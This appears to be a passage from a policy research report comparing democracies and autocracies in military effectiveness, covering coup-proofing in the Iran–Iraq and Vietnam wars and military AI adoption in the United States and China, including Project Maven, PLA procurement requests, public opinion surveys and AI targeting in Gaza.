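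In September 1980 Saddam Hussein invaded Iran, expecting to win within days. Bharadvaj and Woods (2022), in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*, trace the failure to all four kinds of coup-proofing. Iraq sent one division down each of nine roads with no main thrust, so that, in one Iraqi general's words, "we were weak everywhere". Some of the air force thought it was preparing for an exercise until hours before the attack, and its aircraft carried the wrong fuel loads and munitions. Saddam had limited the number of soldiers he sent abroad to learn how to use foreign weapons. Leaders in Baghdad decided even the size of individual trenches, and directed troops into cities when oil fields and highways mattered more. In one place the Iranians opened the sluice gates on a river and flooded 150 Iraqi tanks up to their turrets.

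Iran had a similar problem. Its best units early in the war came from the Shah's old army, which American instructors had trained in the 1970s. The new government distrusted and sidelined these units, and credited their successes to its revolutionary volunteers. Iran and Iraq were in a stalemate from 1982 to 1986, although Iraq had far more and better weapons and Iran had three times as many people.

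Talmadge reports that in 1986 Saddam began to promote Republican Guard officers for competence, let them train realistically, give them more freedom to make decisions and allow more honest reporting. He kept the old restrictions on most other units. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to at least 25. Iran had held the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip, since February 1986. In April 1988, after long rehearsals, the Guard led an attack that retook it in under two days. Several more quick victories followed, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

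Iraq's political system had not changed. Its Polity score was −9 throughout the war, and Saddam still followed the fighting closely enough to ask about individual brigades. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the improvement to Saddam's changing view of the threats he faced. By 1986 he feared the Iranians more than his own generals. He may have been right to worry less about the generals. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that long wars between states make it harder for officers to plot, which lowers the risk of a coup.

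Iran was also exhausted by 1988, Iraq was using nerve gas on a large scale, and Iraq's regular army had grown to about 805,000 men by 1987. Some of these changes explain why Iraq won the war, but they explain less well why the Guard fought better than other Iraqi units, which had the same allies and the same enemy. The comparison between units is also imperfect, because the Guard got first choice of tanks and recruits. Looser control seems to have been necessary for the victories of 1988 but not enough to produce them alone.

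The improvement did not last. Bharadvaj and Woods write that the Iraqi army had the same problems again in 1991 and 2003. In 1991 some units surrendered as soon as they met the American-led coalition, while others fought.

### Why autocracies differ so much

Talmadge's other comparison is between North and South Vietnam. They had similar populations and incomes, and neither was a democracy. The South had massive American aid, but its leaders feared coups and ran most of the army to prevent them. The North's Communist Party interfered in its army just as much, but used its control to promote good commanders and insist on hard training. Northern units usually fought much better. The exception was the South's 1st Division, which the South's leaders treated more like the Northern army, and which performed almost identically to Northern units in major battles.

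All four states in these two comparisons were autocracies, so regime type in the broad sense cannot explain why some of their units fought well and others badly. The ruler's fear of a coup can explain it, because that fear differs between autocracies, changes over time within one, and can lead a ruler to treat two divisions of the same army differently. Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), predicts that autocracies with ambitious foreign aims and little fear of coups will adopt the practices people usually associate with democracies.

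Most democracies have little reason to fear their officers, so they probably run their armies this way more often, which could explain the average advantage that Reiter and Stam found. Talmadge accepts that democracies may do better overall, but she deliberately left them out of her study, so it cannot show how large the difference is. Her study does suggest that an average for autocracies is a poor guide to any one of them. Nazi Germany and Saddam's Iraq in 1980 both had rulers who dominated their officers, yet Germany's army was among the best in the world and Iraq's could not coordinate an advance down nine roads.

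Desch noticed that highly democratic and highly autocratic states both win wars often, while those in the middle of the Polity scale lose more. He suggests that outcomes depend on whether a regime is secure, whatever its type. This fits Talmadge's account, since governments in the middle of the scale are often new or unstable and have the most to fear from their own soldiers.

Security can also change while a regime stays the same. Talmadge points out that the Chinese army fought very well against the United States in 1950 and India in 1962, but rather poorly against Vietnam in 1979, all under the same ruling party. Russia may be a recent case. Bharadvaj and Woods saw all four problems in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine and asked whether its army could learn. The defence ministry later favoured its drone organisation, Rubikon, over ordinary units, much as Saddam favoured the Republican Guard.

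## Military AI in the United States and China

Military AI means machine-learning systems that armed forces use for jobs ranging from sorting satellite pictures to choosing targets. Much of it is software, which an army can install in months. Persuading staffs to trust it and change how they work takes longer, so an early adoption date probably predicts even less about effective use than it does for tanks or radar. Officials, executives and scholars have nonetheless made confident claims about which kind of government will gain most from AI.

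### What the claims assume

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that America's adversaries will go ahead with military AI without pausing to debate its merits. Palantir sells targeting software to the Pentagon, so Karp gains if officials agree. Karp and Zamiska assume that legal and ethical scruples hold democracies back and that autocracies face no comparable constraints.

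Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wants looser rules. In January 2026 he issued a strategy directing the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, and he has complained of "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", the orders governing when soldiers may fire. His position assumes that the rules delay useful systems more than they keep out bad ones. If crews refuse to rely on untested software, dropping the tests could mean that units receive more of it but use less.

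The Carnegie Endowment's summary of *The Compute Coalition*, by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy, says that democracies "have a narrow window to pull ahead" in the infrastructure behind AI. This is more cautious than Kroenig's "built-in advantage" because it treats the opportunity as temporary. It also assumes that computing power turns into military strength. But in *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warn that American companies' lead in AI models does not mean the American military will be better than China's at using AI.

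### From a hundred targets a day to five thousand

The main American example is Project Maven, which the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, approved in April 2017. Its first aim was to find objects in drone video. Work had seen a demonstration of a model that a start-up had trained for $120,000, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. He wanted AI in the field by the end of the year, and the team met that deadline by sending software to special forces in Somalia. According to Lawfare, the operators found it useless and disconnected it.

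Maven therefore took about eight months to reach troops and years to become something they wanted. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports later figures from an official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon. Before Maven, the military processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's large language model, raised it to 5,000.

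That is a fiftyfold increase in processing, but the number of strikes did not rise to match. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran in 2026, or about 340 a day. It struck 1,000 on the opening day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. If the official's figure is right, the software could handle five times as many targets as American forces hit that day and nearly fifteen times the daily average. Something else, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs or the commanders' choices, probably limited the campaign.

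Processing targets faster does not mean choosing them better. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that the military struggled to get good strategic results from the bombing. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. The military is investigating the strike, and Steckler does not say whether Maven played any part in it.

Maven also met resistance that an autocracy would be unlikely to tolerate. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on it, and Google chose not to renew the contract. The programme continued because the general in charge, Jack Shanahan, gave the work to Palantir, according to The Nation (2026). Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic sought limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts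 without those limits. They faced criticism and resignations for it.

### Eight barriers

Steckler interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, and sorts the barriers to the US military's adoption of AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example. He does not ask which barriers exist because the United States is a democracy, so the last column of the table is this report's rough judgement of whether an autocracy's army would face the same difficulty.

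| Barrier | American example | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Vision models small enough for a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Any army |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Any large army |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices bought the parts of one attack drone | Any large army |
| Political obstacles | Members of Congress protect old weapons that provide jobs | Democracy |
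| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | The American economy |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013 and was ready for operations in 2019 | Partly democracy |
| Integration | A ship's captain put off an AI update during combat | Any large army |
| Oversight | Crews wait for permission to fire | Partly democracy |

Political obstacles are the clearest example. When Shanahan asked a House subcommittee to fund a new AI centre, its members wanted a line-by-line account of a budget meant for experiments. He told Steckler he felt "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The government shutdown of 2025, the longest in American history, delayed money for defence contracts. China's leaders face neither this kind of budget questioning nor government shutdowns.

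Testing and oversight are harder to attribute to regime type. Congress wrote the testing rules, but autocrats also have reason to want weapons that work. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent, so even this barrier to fast adoption depends on who is in charge.

Bureaucracy caused much of the shortfall in Replicator, a programme that the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had deliberately given the programme no budget of its own to avoid new bureaucracy. Its money therefore came through the military services, which insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of the services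 chose the drones. Similar divisions hampered the German and Japanese radar programmes under very different governments.

A cheaper drone shows that the American system can also move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company that may have only fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks reverse engineered it from Iran's Shahed, so part of the speed came from copying an autocracy's design.

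The U.S. Army's experience with helicopters and drones fits poorly with the expectation that democracies correct their mistakes. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache helicopters, and the officer who commanded the brigade says that successful missions rose from 80 percent to as many as 95 percent. From 2014, the Army tried a less promising approach, attaching Shadow drones, an ageing design, to Apache squadrons. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could, and some units left theirs behind when they went to war.

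The Army kept the pairing until 2025. Officers who reported success won promotion, and junior leaders had no good channel for saying that the drone was a liability. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. The United States had a free press and contested elections throughout, but these did little to help junior officers challenge their superiors about the drone.

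Steckler expects a total war against a rival such as China to remove political obstacles almost at once and to speed up the bureaucracy. Shortages of components, the hardest technical problems and the work of fitting new systems into units would remain. If he is right, the barriers that come most clearly from democracy are the ones that war removes soonest. Those barriers still matter in peacetime, because he thinks an army's preparations then will count for far more than what it improvises during the war.

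### What China's army asks for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their requests to companies. To study what the PLA wants, Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset closely. The PLA wanted software to track American ships and submarines, predict political unrest and suggest targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

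Most of the contracts were small, and many had to be completed within three to six months of signing. This is the basis for the view that China moves faster. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, which summarizes the team's Foreign Affairs article, quotes their phrase "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation" and attributes part of China's speed to subsidies and tax incentives for companies that adapt civilian products.

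The comparison with the Pentagon is uneven, though, because American programmes that take 12 years produce ships, aircraft and missiles, while Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons among their documents. A fairer American comparison is Maven's first version, which was delivered in Somalia about eight months after approval. That is a little slower than the Chinese deadlines, but those show only when work was due. The documents do not show which Chinese projects produced anything that worked, or whether any unit adopted the results.

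An earlier Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years to see who won the work. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, which state-owned conglomerates have traditionally dominated. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is a tiny part of China's defence budget, which is several hundred billion dollars a year.

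State-owned companies still won the most valuable contracts. But 243 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership, and together these firms won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutes. Two thirds of the firms were founded after 2010. One, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, which is among the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying it with a complete weapon.

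This weakens, but does not remove, a common argument for an American advantage, that only an open economy lets new firms sell to the military. McFaul and colleagues caution that many of the firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state, and they cannot say whether the fusion policy caused the pattern. Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests are open only to companies that have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest firms. The PLA sometimes waives this rule, as when it requested models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023.

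The private firm 100 Trust, which has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek's models, received a one-year ban from military procurement for submitting falsified documents.

### A distrusted officer corps

Many armies are buying AI that helps commanders make decisions, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has an unusual reason for wanting it. They think it hopes AI will compensate for officers whose judgement it does not trust. Chinese military newspapers have complained for about a decade of commanders who cannot assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have had to do these things in combat.

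A ruler who distrusts his officers might be quicker to adopt software that lets a distant headquarters see more and leave fewer decisions to the commander on the spot. But the software needs accurate reports from lower ranks, and Talmadge's account of coup-proofing suggests that officers who fear punishment will report what their superiors want to hear. A model that learns from such reports would repeat their errors and make them look more authoritative. Nobody outside China can yet check how much this happens there.

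Some of the PLA's requests also concern monitoring people. One sought a system for "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on the dangerous websites where they had registered. It was unclear whether they were soldiers or others whose phones the PLA wanted to monitor. Other requests sought to detect private network connections and attempts to reach foreign websites. Such systems might protect secrets, but they could equally help a leadership that worries about its own forces.

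Xi Jinping, China's leader, has good reason to look for corruption, but his purges have reached the people who ran military procurement. The Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former head of the equipment department, and then, in October 2025, nine other generals, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the commission's senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, who had also run the equipment department.

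The purges did not stop small AI purchases in the period for which there are figures. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent, while Li lost his post and then his Party membership. But contracts worth a quarter of a million dollars seldom need a minister's approval. Purges could do more harm by disrupting large programmes or making officers less willing to report that an expensive system has failed, and contract notices do not measure these effects.

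Chinese specialists also have doubts. Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown team reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts warning that several technical problems could keep China from exploiting military AI. American officers make many of the same complaints. The manager of a US Army programme said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and so hard to train models on.

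### Computing power and the spread of skills

According to Steckler, the United States and its allies dominate the market for advanced AI chips, while China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that drones use in larger numbers. Probasco and colleagues judge that China also trails the United States in developing the most advanced AI models.

The American lead in chips has more to do with specialised manufacturing and export controls than with regime type. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands supply much of what the most advanced chips require, and all four are democracies that cooperate closely with the United States. Regime type may help explain that cooperation, just as it partly explained who could buy American drones.

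The PLA wants American chips. Its requests mention Nvidia and AMD products and ask for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use these requests to support tighter controls. But many of the jobs the PLA wants done, such as recognising ships in satellite images, need far less computing power than training a leading language model. Maven's increase from 100 to 1,000 targets a day came from computer vision. Only the later increase to 5,000 came with a frontier language model, one of the most advanced available.

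The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that inventions with many uses, such as electricity, most benefit the country that adopts them most widely, which depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Steckler applies the same reasoning to armed forces, where a country with the best AI model gains little if only a few headquarters use it.

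American forces have had trouble putting AI and drones to use. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The Army's main course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Officers who joined an Army scholarship programme in AI have had worse promotion prospects than the Army at large, which gives others a strong reason not to join.

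Steckler believes that China has invested in the means of spreading technology that the United States struggles with most. Ding, however, has argued that China's economy is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. The PLA's contracts cannot resolve this disagreement because they record what it ordered, not how many units use it. Ding's argument does not imply that either regime type has an automatic advantage. A state needs schools, technicians and units that can keep what works, and governments of both types have provided these, some well and some badly.

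### Are democracies more squeamish?

If moral scruples slow democracies' adoption of military AI, the effect should appear in what people accept and in what armies do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey, begun in January 2026, of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The mildest use was finding supply routes in satellite images, and the most extreme was a defensive system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

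| Country | Average of all six uses | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 |
| Britain | 4.61 | 3.89 |

Chinese respondents were the most favourable overall, as the claim predicts, but Taiwanese respondents were almost as favourable and were more favourable towards the fully autonomous weapon. Taiwan is a democracy threatened by a much stronger neighbour. Britain was the only country where support for any use fell below the midpoint of 4. About 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

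Opinions about AI in general explain much of the difference between Chinese and American support for its military use. Jungherr and colleagues found that each extra point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support for military use. Chinese respondents scored 0.69 points higher than Americans on that belief, which would account for about 0.31 of the 0.51-point gap in support.

The survey includes only one autocracy, so it cannot estimate the effect of regime type. Chinese respondents may also have given answers they thought safe, and Jungherr and colleagues advise treating the national averages as approximate. The public also has less influence on weapons policy in China. Still, American public opinion seems unlikely to slow adoption much. Americans rated even the fully autonomous weapon above the midpoint, although they agreed strongly that machines should never decide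 matters of life and death without human control.

American rules are also looser than the claim suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves commanders much room to decide what is appropriate. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The United States was a democracy bound by the same law of armed conflict in both wars, but its commanders had changed how much risk to civilians they would accept.

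Democracies differ from one another at least as much. Israel used AI systems in Gaza that identified buildings and people as possible targets. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites investigative reporting that one of them, Habsora, recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of junior militants, faster than human analysts could. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person another system, Lavender, had marked before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check every target independently.

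Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, asked American officials about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), they thought Israel had acted legally but was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" more than the United States. The two armies faced different wars, and the accounts of Israel's practice come largely from anonymous sources. Even so, if one democracy can cut human review to seconds while another keeps several layers of approval, democracy alone does not determine how quickly a military reviews targets. An American government could adopt Israel's practice at any time, and American targeting in Iran has already moved some way toward it.

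In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and targeting systems, including Lavender, British facial recognition vans and the platform Chinese police use to monitor people in Xinjiang. They found weak safeguards, pooled government data and staff who ignored the rules in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features that enable abuse to differ sharply between regimes. Because they chose systems that already raised these concerns and had enough public documentation in English, their study shows that democracies can build such systems but not that they do so as often as autocracies.

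### Facial recognition

Regime type may matter more when AI is used to protect a ruler from his own people. Hariri and Wingender expected autocrats to want modern arms for this reason, yet autocracies did not adopt them faster on average. Every government has a reason to buy rifles and tanks, because they can also be used against foreign enemies. Facial recognition is more useful against protesters in a city than on a battlefield.

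In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied records of unrest and government contracts across China. After unrest, local officials bought more facial recognition technology, and places that had bought more later had less unrest. The firms that won these contracts later developed more new software for both the state and commercial customers. Government spending on political control therefore funded some innovation, which runs against the idea that only open societies innovate.

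*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. Wealth or friendship with China is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern should then have appeared in their other purchases too.

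This is some of the best evidence that a political system affects what a government adopts, but it concerns police equipment. Democracies buy such equipment too, as the British vans show, and their reasons may differ only in degree. A system that sorts targets for an air force does nothing to keep a ruler in power, so there is less reason to expect autocracies to rush to adopt it. There would be more reason to expect this of software that scores the loyalty of officers, since it could help a ruler stay in power.
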